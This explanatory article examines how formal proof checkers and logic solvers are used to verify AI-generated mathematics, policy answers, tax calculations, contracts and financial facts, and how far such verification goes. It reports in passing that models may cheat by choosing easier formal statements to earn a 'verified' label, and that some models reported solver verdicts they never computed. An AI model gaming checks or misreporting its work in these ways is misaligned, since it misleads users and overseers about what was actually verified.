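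OpenAI's theorem may still be true. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code does not verify the written proof, and they take no position on whether that proof is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians who want to use a lemma from the paper still have to check it by hand.

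A chatbot could reduce the problem by discarding its draft argument and writing a new explanation from the accepted proof, but Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone would still have to check that the explanation matches the proof. They also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no program can solve in every case. That result concerns the worst case, so a translator could still do well on most ordinary text.

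Harmonic's output also mixes checked and unchecked material. Achim describes it as Lean code with many comments that explain the proof to the reader. Lean does not check comments, so a reader who relies on them instead of the code is relying on unverified prose in a verified file.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Many more people faced the same difficulty in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, most of them written by one of its unreleased models. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company posed about 4,000 problems to the model and grouped the resulting papers into 372 families. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

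Only some of the papers came with Lean proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a formalization. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports, citing a company representative, that OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification.

OpenAI disclosed this, describing the manuscripts as raw research data and warning that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). But some headlines left out such caveats. The headline of ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) presents 372 families of claimed results as solved problems, although the article notes that other experts had not reviewed all of the work. Techno-Science's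 headline calls the proofs novel, while its text warns that a formal proof does not establish novelty.

Errors appeared within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more. Fakti credits an internal OpenAI audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

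The withdrawals do not give an error rate for the rest. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who later tested the Riemann Hypothesis proof, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs without Lean code. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. This would help readers judge the unlabelled papers, because a model that solves most of what it attempts deserves more trust than one that seldom succeeds.

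OpenAI had already learned that its own confidence in a proof could not replace a formal check. In February 2026 it published attempts at the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that answers to such problems are hard to verify without expert review. After hearing from experts, the company said that at least five attempts were probably right, but it withdrew its confidence in another, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports.

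The papers with Lean code also need a more precise label. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 13% of them does not state the paper's main theorem, and a reader who saw only "formalized in Lean" would not know which ones. For each paper, OpenAI could name the theorem that Lean accepted and record whether a mathematician had compared it with the written version. It could separately record whether anyone had read the written proof.

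### Why readers need the label

Before language models, mathematicians could learn something about a proof from how it was written. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Live Science in *'Proof by intimidation'* that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said. A model's arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong.

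Bad writing is also an unreliable sign that a result is wrong. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), one mathematician says a paper from the October release was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish. Neither reaction shows that the theorems are false. An editor who rejected every badly written AI paper could discard correct results along with the errors.

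Asking another chatbot is not much better. Information Age reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about one of the high-profile results, called it "a serious hallucination" and advised against citing it without a complete expert audit. The advice was reasonable, but the diagnosis was itself an unverified statement by a language model, so a reader would have to check it too.

Tao thinks requiring AI systems to write in a formally verified language would "in principle" solve most of the problem of convincing but incorrect proofs. He also warns that models "will cheat like crazy" to reach a given goal. A model given the goal of earning a "verified" label could choose an easier formal statement, which would raise u. A separate system should therefore write or check the statement.

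People, sometimes even experts, also take labels to mean more than they do. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom's website listed them as open, but The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom uses "open" to mean that he personally does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

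A "verified" label can also lead readers to assume that a result is original. Scientific American reports that the key step in one result from OpenAI's Astra combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and that OpenAI's first announcement did not appear to acknowledge them. A proof checker would accept the result whether the ideas were new or old. Readers could also take expert advice as approval of the proofs. A group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study advised OpenAI on the October release, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that this was not an endorsement.

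These episodes suggest that the label should include its own definition, although they involve researchers and journalists and so do not measure how often an ordinary user would misread a tick beside a chatbot's answer. Instead of "verified", the chatbot could write "Lean accepted a proof of the following claim", state the claim with its assumptions in plain language, and mark the rest of the reply as unchecked. For the question about whole numbers between 1 and 10, the claim would read "there are 8 whole numbers greater than 1 and less than 10". A user who had meant to include both ends could then see the mistake without knowing Lean.

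## Checking answers against written rules

Outside mathematics, proof checking works best on questions settled by written rules, such as a company's leave policy, a tax authority's instructions for its forms, or a developer's specification for a program. In each case, the rules come from someone with the authority to set them. Whether an employee may take 15 days off follows from the company's policy, as a theorem follows from axioms, but facts such as a stranger's birthday don't follow from any set of rules.

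The idea is older than chatbots. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) dates the use of symbolic solvers in law to 1970, and in 1986 a British group published the British Nationality Act as a logic program. People had to write such programs by hand, which is slow. *Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US tax agency needed more than two years and $16 million to build its filing system, Direct File. Language models can translate rules into programs much faster, but they make the same kinds of mistakes as they do in mathematics.

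### A leave policy in a solver

Suppose a company's handbook allows full-time employees with at least 12 months' service to take up to 20 days of study leave a year. In SMT-LIB, a standard language for such conditions, the rule could read:

```
(declare-const fullTime Bool)
(declare-const months Int)
(declare-const days Int)
(declare-const allowed Bool)
(assert (= allowed (and fullTime (>= months 12) (<= days 20))))
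```

The first four lines declare the variables, each either true or false (`Bool`) or a whole number (`Int`). The last line defines the leave as allowed exactly when all three conditions hold. Operators come first, so `(>= months 12)` means months is at least 12.

An employee writes that she works full-time, joined 18 months ago and would like 15 days. The chatbot replies that she may take them. A language model translates her message into three facts, and the chatbot's answer into the claim `allowed`:

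```
(assert fullTime)
(assert (= months 18))
(assert (= days 15))
```

An SMT solver is a program that decides automatically whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold together. To test the answer, the system adds its opposite, `(assert (not allowed))`, to the rule and the facts. The solver finds that these conditions cannot all hold, because 18 is at least 12 and 15 is at most 20. The answer therefore follows from the policy. A second test, with the answer itself in place of its opposite, separates a contradiction from a missing fact:

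| Employee's message | Chatbot's answer | Can the answer be true? | Can it be false? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months, 15 days | Yes | Yes | No | The answer follows |
| Full-time, 8 months, 15 days | Yes | No | Yes | The answer contradicts the rules |
| Full-time, 15 days | Yes | Yes | Yes | The answer depends on a missing fact |

In the last case, the solver can also return an example of each possibility. The leave is allowed at 12 months' service but not at 11, so the chatbot can ask about length of service.

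A small change to the rule can alter these findings. If the translator had written `(=> (and fullTime (>= months 12) (<= days 20)) allowed)`, the rule would allow leave when all three conditions hold but would not rule it out otherwise. The solver could then no longer reject the answer to the employee with eight months' service, and would report a missing fact instead.

The language model doesn't have to write a proof here because the solver does the search. But the solver's language is more limited than Lean's, and it is a much larger program to trust than Lean's kernel.

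### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

*Logic-LM* (2023) and *LINC* (2023) established the practice of pairing language models with logic solvers. In *Logic-LM*, a language model translates a problem into a symbolic language, a deterministic solver works out the answer, and an interpreter restates the result in prose. *LINC* translates premises and conclusions into first-order logic, a general language for statements about objects and their properties, and passes them to a theorem prover. It improved results in nearly every setting tested, and its mistakes differed from those of a model reasoning in prose.

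Both systems translate the background rules again for each question. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that translates them once. AWS previewed it in 2024 and made it generally available in 2025.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes software that extracts rules from a document a customer uploads, such as a staff handbook. The software splits the document into passages, and a language model turns the statements in each passage into variables and rules. Malformed rules go back to the model for repair. The software then merges variables that appear to mean the same thing. One 274-page document yielded 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

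Each variable has a description in ordinary English. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. If the description of `tenureMonths` is only "How long the employee has worked", the model may not convert "2 years" into 24. A better description gives the unit and an example of the conversion.

People can then review the result without reading SMT-LIB. A "fidelity report" breaks the document into single statements and links every rule and variable to the statements that support it. Software templates, not a language model, turn the rules into structured English, which avoids another source of hallucination. The solver also generates scenarios for the reviewer to judge. For the study-leave policy, one scenario might be that the company refuses 20 days to a full-time employee with exactly 12 months' service. A reviewer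 who says the policy doesn't allow this would expose a translation that had changed "at least 12" to "more than 12".

When the chatbot answers a question, several language models separately translate the question and the answer into facts and claims. The solver compares their translations, and the share that agree becomes a confidence score. The check then returns one or more of seven verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | What AWS recommends |
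|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and facts imply the answer | Send the answer and record the supporting rules |
| Invalid | The answer contradicts the rules | Withhold it, or rewrite it using the rules it broke |
| Satisfiable | The answer could be true or false | Add the missing condition, ask the user or attach a caveat |
| Impossible | The stated facts conflict with the rules or with one another | Look for a contradiction in the message or the policy |
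| Translation ambiguous | The models disagreed about the meaning | Ask the user, or improve the variable descriptions |
| No translations | Some or all of the text matches no variable | Add variables if the text is relevant |
| Too complex | The text or rules exceed the system's capacity | Shorten the text or simplify the policy |

The service only reports these findings. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the customer's software decides whether to send, rewrite or withhold the answer. A "valid" result covers only the parts of the text that the policy's variables can express. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which could pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine.

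### Rewriting a failed answer

When a check fails, the chatbot can use the result to correct its answer. Suppose the employee does not mention her length of service and the chatbot simply says yes. The check returns "satisfiable", with one scenario in which she has worked there for 12 months and the answer is right, and another in which she has worked there for 11 months and it is wrong. The chatbot can then change its answer to "Yes, if you have worked here for at least 12 months", which follows from the policy.

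An and colleagues tried this on policies from six businesses. After three rounds of rewriting, the share of answers rated "valid" rose from 9% to 46%. Within five rounds, 83% of the answers first rated "invalid" became "valid", compared with 69% of those first rated "satisfiable", 25% of the ambiguous ones and none of the impossible ones. The low rates for the last two groups are to be expected, because rewording an answer cannot supply a missing variable or resolve a clash between two rules.

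These percentages are the checker's own verdicts. In a separate experiment, the researchers let a model rewrite answers for up to ten rounds, then asked a panel of three language-model judges to assess them. The checks approved 23.6% of the final answers. The panel's reported score implies that it rejected more than four in ten of those approved answers. But the panel was harsh, having approved only a third of the correct answers in an earlier test, so many of its rejections may be mistaken. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how many of the rewritten answers were right.

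### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS's launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), doesn't define the 99% figure or identify the data behind it. The figure probably refers to what An and colleagues call soundness, which is 1 minus the fraction of all decisions that were wrong approvals.

They tested the checks on ConditionalQA, a set of questions about 59 documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. To create wrong answers, the team removed conditions, reversed claims or merged contradictory conditions. This gave 377 correct answers and 186 that the checks should not approve. The checks assessed each one three times:

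| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Wrong or unsupported answers | 10 | 548 |

The checks wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. Soundness counts only wrong approvals as errors, so a checker that never approved anything would score 100%. The checks approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and 5.6% of their approvals were wrong. Their accuracy, the share of decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

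An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, soundness, rewards abstention, and they report the other figures beside it. They argue that a company running a chatbot wants to know how often a request will end in a wrong approval, and that it can rewrite unapproved answers or pass them to a person. That is reasonable for the company, but a customer who reads an approved answer needs to know how often approved answers are wrong, and soundness can hide this. If half of a chatbot's answers were wrong and the checks behaved as they did in the test, soundness would still be 99.1%, but nearly 11% of approvals would be wrong. If only a tenth of the answers were wrong, about 1.3% of approvals would be wrong.

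The panel of language models is a useful comparison because it applied no formal logic. When all three judges had to agree, it approved 366 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, so 7.6% of its approvals were wrong. The formal checks approved a third as many wrong answers, but also less than half as many correct ones.

Nobody had reviewed the rules in that test. The researchers also compared the automatic rules for an airline's refund policy with a version that people had spent several hours correcting. With the corrected rules, wrong approvals fell from two to none across 62 test cases, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. This suggests that reviewing the rules is worth the effort, but this comparison included only 18 wrong answers, and the people correcting the rules had access to about two-thirds of the cases.

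All these results come from the service's developers. They note that their artificial errors may not resemble the errors real chatbots make. Their altered dataset is not public, and no independent test of the service appears to have been published.

### Tax calculations

Academic studies of tax make it easier to see which part of the translation causes trouble. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, used 100 invented cases based on nine sections of the US tax code. Models either calculated the tax themselves or wrote a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, that calculated it. In a third version, people had already translated the law, and the model translated only the facts of the case, with five similar cases as examples. Each cell shows the number of correct answers, wrong answers and cases without an answer:

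| Method | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calculates the tax | 48 / 52 / 0 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 76 / 24 / 0 |
| Model translates the law and the facts | 39 / 31 / 30 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 53 / 13 / 34 |
| Model translates only the facts | 87 / 8 / 5 | 81 / 13 / 6 | 86 / 9 / 5 |

When GPT-5 translated everything, about 20% of the answers it gave were wrong, only slightly fewer than when it did the calculations itself. Translating the law by hand reduced the error rate to 9.5%. Requiring two methods to agree reduced errors further. GPT-4.1's own calculation matched the result from the hand-translated law in 47 cases, and all 47 were correct.

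Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what the mistakes would cost. They counted any overpayment in full, added a 20% penalty for large underpayments, and charged $270 for each case that needed a human expert. With hand-translated law, GPT-4.1 made eight errors and GPT-5 made nine, but the average cost per case was $248 for GPT-4.1 and $16 for GPT-5. The estimate for GPT-4.1 is very uncertain because a few large errors dominate it, but the comparison still shows why an error rate alone is a poor measure of harm.

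The dataset's creators edited the law to remove ambiguity, and the correct answers come from the same hand-written translation that the models received. Real taxpayers must work from the unedited law, without a translation that determines the correct answers.

*Law and Order* works with real tax forms. Its software gives a language model the official instructions and prompts it to write one small Lean function for each box on the form, for a total of more than 10,000 lines. It then runs the program on worked examples and has the model repair any function that gives a wrong value. The final test uses tax returns prepared by accountants that the system has not seen.

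For the 2025 tax year, GPT-6 got 38% of returns completely right unaided and 66% with web search. Its translated program got 95% right at the first attempt and 100% after repair. Claude Opus 5.5 got 64% right with web search and 85% with the repaired program. These comparisons are approximate because the methods may not have been tested on the same returns. The paper describes a test set of 51 returns, but 38%, 66% and 95% are not possible scores out of 51. The scores without a translated program fit a total of 50, and the scores with one fit a total of 40.

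Although the program is in Lean, this is testing rather than proof, and the test returns ran only about 73% of the program's branches. The researchers therefore took 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 and tried to prove that each matched a trusted program for every possible input. They succeeded for 43. Six of the other seven contained errors by Opus, or 12% of the sample. Opus's repaired programs had got only 1% to 3.5% of boxes wrong on the test returns, which had not triggered some of the mistakes that proof found.

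The seventh mismatch was an error in the trusted program, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit when the official instructions specify $200,000.

### Contracts and program specifications

Contracts rely on more unstated assumptions than tax forms do. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied confidentiality agreements, using a dataset in which people had marked whether a clause supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. They relabelled 400 examples by strict logic. In 89 of them, the original annotators had marked the statement as supported or contradicted, but that conclusion needed an assumption that the contract does not contain.

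One agreement covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Most readers would conclude that this includes spoken information, but a solver can reach that conclusion only if someone adds the premise that speech is a form of disclosure. Even the two annotators, who both used the strict definition, agreed on only 81% of examples.

Wang and colleagues asked five models to translate the clauses, then either let each model report the result or ran the solver Z3 themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0% when it reported the result and 74.5% when Z3 produced it. The other four models also scored higher when they reported the result, by 5 to 21 percentage points. Part of the gap arose because the models' Z3 code did not run. But in 15% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, they also reported verdicts that Z3 would not have given, because they answered from their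 own informal reasoning instead of running the solver as instructed.

A developer can prevent this by having ordinary software run the solver and record its output. Stopping a model from inventing premises is harder. In one example, a clause required each party to return materials on request, and the translation added permissions and continuing obligations.

Program specifications raise a similar problem, because the developer's intention may be written down only in a sentence or two. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a process that translates the developer's intention and the documentation into formal conditions, then proves that the program meets them. The paper does not call this end-to-end verification, because nobody has formally proved that the translations are correct.

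### Where written rules run out

Suppose the leave policy also requires "reasonable notice". A translator can create a true-or-false variable called `reasonableNotice`, but then the chatbot has to decide whether three days is reasonable, and the solver accepts the chatbot's answer. Alternatively, the translator can choose a number that the solver can check, such as 14 days, but the company never set that limit. With "promptly" and "good cause", the translator must likewise either leave the judgement to the chatbot or invent a rule.

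Exceptions cause trouble because ordinary logic doesn't let one rule override another. The airline policy that An and colleagues studied first says that passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund, but later allows refunds in special circumstances, such as when the airline denied the passenger boarding. The software translated both as unconditional rules. When it checked a correct answer about denied boarding, it returned "impossible", because one rule granted the refund and the other refused it.

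Contradictory rules imply every conclusion, so a system that tested only whether an answer followed from them would approve both "yes" and "no". Amazon's software guards against this by checking for contradictions first. But the check does not show whether a contradiction arose because the author forgot to write "unless" or because two departments wrote incompatible policies.

Some systems leave the repair to a language model. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law* (2026) describes one called L4L, which sends the conflicting conditions back to a model so that it can revise the legal constraints. This may correct a bad translation, but if the conflict is in the law itself, the model can restore consistency only by changing what the law requires.

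Rules also change. AWS lets customers save numbered versions of a policy that nobody can edit afterwards, which is useful for audits. But if the company raises its limit to 25 days and no one installs the new version, the checks will reject a correct answer about 22 days and cite the old rule as proof. The company also still needs the old version after installing the new one, because an employee may ask about leave she took last year.

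Finally, the system can correctly apply a rule that is itself wrong. If a handbook allows fewer days than the law requires, an answer that follows the handbook will pass. The same would happen to a tax return checked against the program with the $400,000 error. A valid verdict also depends on the employee's statement that she works full-time, which the solver cannot check.

### Who settles the gaps

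Supporters of formalization reply that the rules already had these defects, and that translation reveals them to people who can fix them. The airline policy provides some evidence. People reviewing its rules noticed that it did not cover a death on the day of travel. It was also unclear whether a passenger delayed by five hours could claim a refund after taking the flight. A chatbot without formal rules would probably have given different passengers different answers.

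Wang and colleagues propose a way to focus this work. When a statement does not follow from a contract, the solver would look for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the verdict, and a lawyer would accept or reject them. For the confidentiality agreement, the lawyer would decide whether disclosure "in any form" includes speech. The lawyer could answer that immediately, without listing every background assumption in advance. Wang and colleagues have not yet tested the idea with lawyers.

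Reviewers also need to understand what the formal rules permit. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) examines the rules that decide who may open which files in a cloud system. These rules are already in a formal language, but administrators often misjudge their effects. Language models explain the rules fluently but don't reason about them precisely. The researchers' tool compares each model-written summary with the requests the rules allow, and substitutes a formally derived summary if the match is poor. On the hardest task in a user study, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy from 39% to 93%.

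This reply is strongest for conflicts and missing conditions, because a solver can detect them. It is weaker for vague words, since a solver won't flag a variable called `reasonableNotice`. Many vague words are also deliberate. Requiring "reasonable" notice lets a manager treat a family emergency differently from a holiday, and requiring 14 days would remove that discretion.

The person who finds a gap may also lack the authority to close it. An airline can rewrite its refund policy, but a tax adviser who finds two readings of a statute has to wait for a court or the legislature to settle the meaning. Until then, a chatbot can properly do no more than identify the unresolved condition. It could tell the employee that she meets the requirements for hours, service and length of leave, but that her manager has to decide whether her notice is reasonable.

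## Checking facts about the world

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. Most claims people want checked, such as dates, doses and quotations, are premises or depend on them. Lean does not check whether premises are true, so a proof cannot establish that such a claim is true. A company can set the premises of its leave policy by writing them down, but nobody can set the year of a past court decision that way.

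An example from *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) shows how a fact enters a proof. The text to translate is "The cat is blue. If someone is blue then they are nice." The Lean version, with its proof, is:

```
axiom obj : Type
axiom Cat : obj
axiom Blue : obj → Prop
axiom Nice : obj → Prop
axiom T1 : Blue Cat
axiom R1 : ∀ x : obj, Blue x → Nice x
theorem goal : Nice Cat := R1 Cat T1
```

Lean accepts the theorem whatever colour the cat is. The command `#print axioms goal` would list `T1` and `R1` among the assumptions, so a reader would at least know what to check.

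A second proof could derive `T1` from other premises, such as that a camera recorded a blue cat and that it records colours correctly. But someone would then have to check the camera. Every chain of proofs, however long, starts from an observation or a record that somebody has to trust.

*SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), cites an ethnography of American fact-checking organisations which found that human checkers also compare claims with accepted sources, not directly with the world. A formal system can start from the same sources, so its value depends on how it gets its premises and how much it derives from them.

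### A prime number, a dose and a court case

| Claim | What a proof derives | What someone has to look up | What could be false after a successful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "17 is prime" | The whole claim | Nothing | The translation |
| "This dose exceeds the leaflet's limit for a 20 kg child" | The limit in milligrams, and the comparison | The leaflet's rule, the dose and the child's weight | The translation, or anything looked up |
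| "This court decided this case in 1998" | Nothing | The court, the case and the year | The whole claim |

To prove that 17 is prime, Lean only has to check that 2, 3 and 4 do not divide it. If 17 were the product of two smaller numbers, one of them would be below 5, because 5 × 5 is 25. The only other thing the proof needs is the definition of a prime number.

For the dose, suppose a leaflet allows at most 15 mg per kilogram of body weight in a single dose, and a parent plans to give 400 mg. These figures are invented and are not medical advice. The claim becomes:

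```
theorem over_limit (limit weight dose : ℝ)
    (leaflet : limit = 15 * weight)
    (child : weight = 20) (planned : dose = 400) :
    dose > limit := by linarith
```

The limit is 15 × 20 = 300 mg, so the planned dose is too high, and Lean accepts the proof. It would accept the same proof even if the chatbot had misremembered the leaflet and the real figure was 25 mg per kilogram, which would make the limit 500 mg. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the chatbot recalled 25 when the leaflet said 15, it could prove that 400 mg was within the limit and tell the parent that an overdose had been verified as safe.

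The proof is still useful here because it reduces the question to three figures, which the parent can compare with the leaflet, the bottle and the bathroom scales. But because the claim concerns the leaflet's limit, the proof does not show whether that limit is safe for a child with a kidney condition.

The proof of the court claim would consist of an axiom giving the year as 1998 and a theorem repeating it. Lean would accept this even if neither the case nor the court existed. A search of the court's records would show whether the claim is true, and a proof would add nothing.

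### Consistency among a model's own answers

Some researchers look for errors by testing whether a model's answers contradict one another, which requires no outside source. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites an experiment in which Meta's Llama 2 answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. One of those answers must be wrong. Other tests check whether a model that accepts "p" and "if p then q" also accepts "q".

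A 2021 system called BeliefBank stores a model's answers and repairs contradictions with a weighted MaxSAT solver, a program that looks for the consistent set of answers that overrides as little confidence as possible. Suppose a chatbot makes these three statements about an invented case:

| Statement | Model's confidence |
|---|---|
| The court decided the case in 1998 | 0.8 |
| Judge Moreau took part in the decision | 0.7 |
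| Judge Moreau retired in 1995 | 0.6 |

If retired judges cannot take part in decisions, the three statements cannot all be true. The solver drops the statement about retirement because it has the lowest confidence. But if the court decided the case in 1993, the solver has dropped a true statement and kept a false one. The solver can detect the conflict, but it chooses which statement to drop based on the model's confidence, which may be misplaced.

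*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar check to a series of questions about one case file. After each answer, a solver tests whether all the model's commitments so far can be true together. If they can't, the solver identifies a group of conflicting statements to repair. The check suits a case file because the file supplies the facts, and the model mainly has to avoid contradicting them.

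Developers can also train models to be consistent. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) fine-tuned a model to agree with a given set of facts and rules. They report that this improved consistency more than earlier methods did. The facts came from outside the model, so the model would also learn any errors in them.

Comparing a model's answers to the same question is better at catching guesses than mistakes the model makes consistently. Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard in which a model abstains if its two answers to a question disagree, but this cannot catch a wrong answer that the model gives twice.

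*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) uses a more demanding test, in which the model explains a claim once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false. Given "The capital of Australia is Sydney", a model that has learned the correct answer mentions Canberra both times. However, if the model has firmly learned the wrong answer, it could defend Sydney in both explanations and look just as consistent. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) enforces logical constraints on a model's answers. It acknowledges that these constraints do not guarantee that the individual judgements are correct, and warns against relying on the method for medical, legal or financial decisions.

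### Comparing a claim with a database

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a case, the relation "decided in" and the year 1998. A program can look for a claim in the graph or test whether the claim contradicts what is there. For the court case, there are several possible results:

| What the database contains | Finding |
|---|---|
| The case, with the year 1998 | Supported |
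| The case, with the year 1996, and a rule that each case has one year of decision | Contradicted |
| The case, with the year 1996, but no such rule | Unsettled, since the court may have ruled twice |
| No record of the case | Unsettled, unless the database lists every case the court has decided |

The last row is a common source of error. Under the open-world assumption, a fact that is missing from a database may still be true. Kekatos and colleagues found that researchers routinely treat a missing link in a knowledge graph as evidence that a claim is false. In a chatbot, this would produce false alarms about obscure facts, which are also the facts that language models are most likely to get wrong. Treating a missing entry as false would be justified for a complete court register, but most databases are incomplete.

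A database can also include an ontology, a set of rules about which kinds of thing can have which properties. If a claim gives a town a property that only a person can have, a reasoning program can identify the conflict and the rules behind it. This catches confused categories but not errors within a category, such as a wrong year.

Claims in ordinary language are harder to look up than a single link. "Unemployment is falling" does not specify a country, a period, or whether the figures are first estimates or revised ones. Kekatos and colleagues found no generally adopted formal language for recording such details. Partial progress includes a dataset that pairs 43,821 claims with logical formulas that can express comparisons and counts.

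Of the 121 works the survey classified, only 30 applied formal or similarly checkable methods directly to fact-checking and related problems. Another 57 described methods from other fields that might be useful. The survey found no study that measured how often translating a claim into logic changes its meaning during fact-checking. Without that figure, nobody can estimate how often a "verified" label on a general fact is wrong, as one can for mathematics.

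### Using company filings as premises

Financial reports are among the best sources for this method because companies have already done part of the translation. American companies attach machine-readable tags, in a format called XBRL, to the figures they file with the regulator. Each tag records what a figure measures, its period and its unit.

Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, use these tags to check a chatbot's answers. One of their questions asks for Apple's total operating expenses in the 2025 financial year. The system works in four steps:

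1. A language model reads the question and proposes which figures and which formula are needed.
2. Ordinary software finds the tagged figures for that year, $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling, general and administrative costs.
3. The software looks for a source for the formula, such as the filing's own record of how its totals add up. It does not take the formula from the chatbot's answer.
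4. The solver Z3 tests whether the answer agrees with the result, $62,151 million, to within half a million dollars.

If the chatbot answered $57,467 million, Apple's figure for the previous year, Z3 would reject it. If the software cannot find a figure or a source for the formula, the system abstains.

Hall and colleagues tested the system with answers from six language models on three sets of questions. It accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of the 18 combinations. For four of the models, they also compared it with three checkers that use no formal logic. The "judge" is a language model that reads retrieved passages and decides whether to accept the answer. FinDVer also has a language model explain its verdict, and VerifierFC generates ten lines of reasoning and selects one with a trained ranking model. The table shows how many answers each checker accepted, with approximate numbers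 where the paper gives only percentages:

| Checker | Qwen3-30B, 600 questions: right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | GPT-5.5, 403 questions: right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 166 | 87 | about 371 | 31 |
| FinDVer | about 259 | 34 | about 355 | 30 |
| VerifierFC | about 77 | 27 | about 314 | 19 |
| VeriFin | 304 | 0 | 282 | 0 |

With Qwen3-30B, VeriFin accepted more right answers than any other checker and no wrong ones. With the stronger GPT-5.5, avoiding wrong answers meant that VeriFin accepted about 90 fewer right answers than the judge did.

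False alarms also matter more with a strong model. On the 600 questions in the first comparison, GPT-5.5 made only three mistakes. VeriFin rejected all three, but it also rejected 37 correct answers. Some of these false alarms came from choosing the wrong premises, as when it compared a correct answer for 2025 with figures for 2026.

Zero wrong acceptances is weak evidence of reliability when the system accepts few answers. In one test it accepted only ten, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of accepted answers that are right runs from 69.2% to 100%. For the 560 answers it accepted from GPT-5.5 on the larger set, the interval starts at 99.3%. Kekatos and colleagues report that VeriFin rejected 600 incorrect claims, but this overstates the evidence, because only 92 of the 600 answers in the test they appear to mean were incorrect.

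The tests also suited the system. Hall and colleagues built the 600 questions from the filings' records of how totals add up, and VeriFin takes formulas from those same records. VeriFin's list of financial definitions also includes 19 written specifically for another test set. VerifierFC ran on GPT-4o-mini and FinDVer on Claude Haiku 4.5, so a leading model of late 2026 might do better as a checker without formal logic.

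The conflicts VeriFin finds can also help a model correct its answers. Qwen3-30B corrected 46.3% of its rejected answers on the first attempt when it was given details of the conflict, compared with 6.5% when it was only asked to try again. The two percentages come from different groups of answers, so the comparison is rough.

A "verified" answer here is one that agrees with the filing, so if the company overstated its revenue, the chatbot will repeat the false figure and the solver will accept it. *FinVerify* (2026), a later system for the same task, warns of such "false assurance" and notes that an accepted claim is not an audit opinion. Its developers use it only to flag claims for a human reviewer, never to approve them.

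### Reading sources without formal logic

Most of the contents of court judgments, news reports and medical leaflets have no equivalent of XBRL tags. To reason from them formally, a system needs a language model to turn their sentences into premises, and the model can make the same translation errors as in mathematics. For this reason, *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026), which translates written reasoning into logic and checks each step, does not call its method end-to-end verification. Kekatos and colleagues call a valid proof of a mistranslated claim a "confidently wrong certificate". They consider it worse than no certificate because it survives scrutiny that a verdict without a proof would not.

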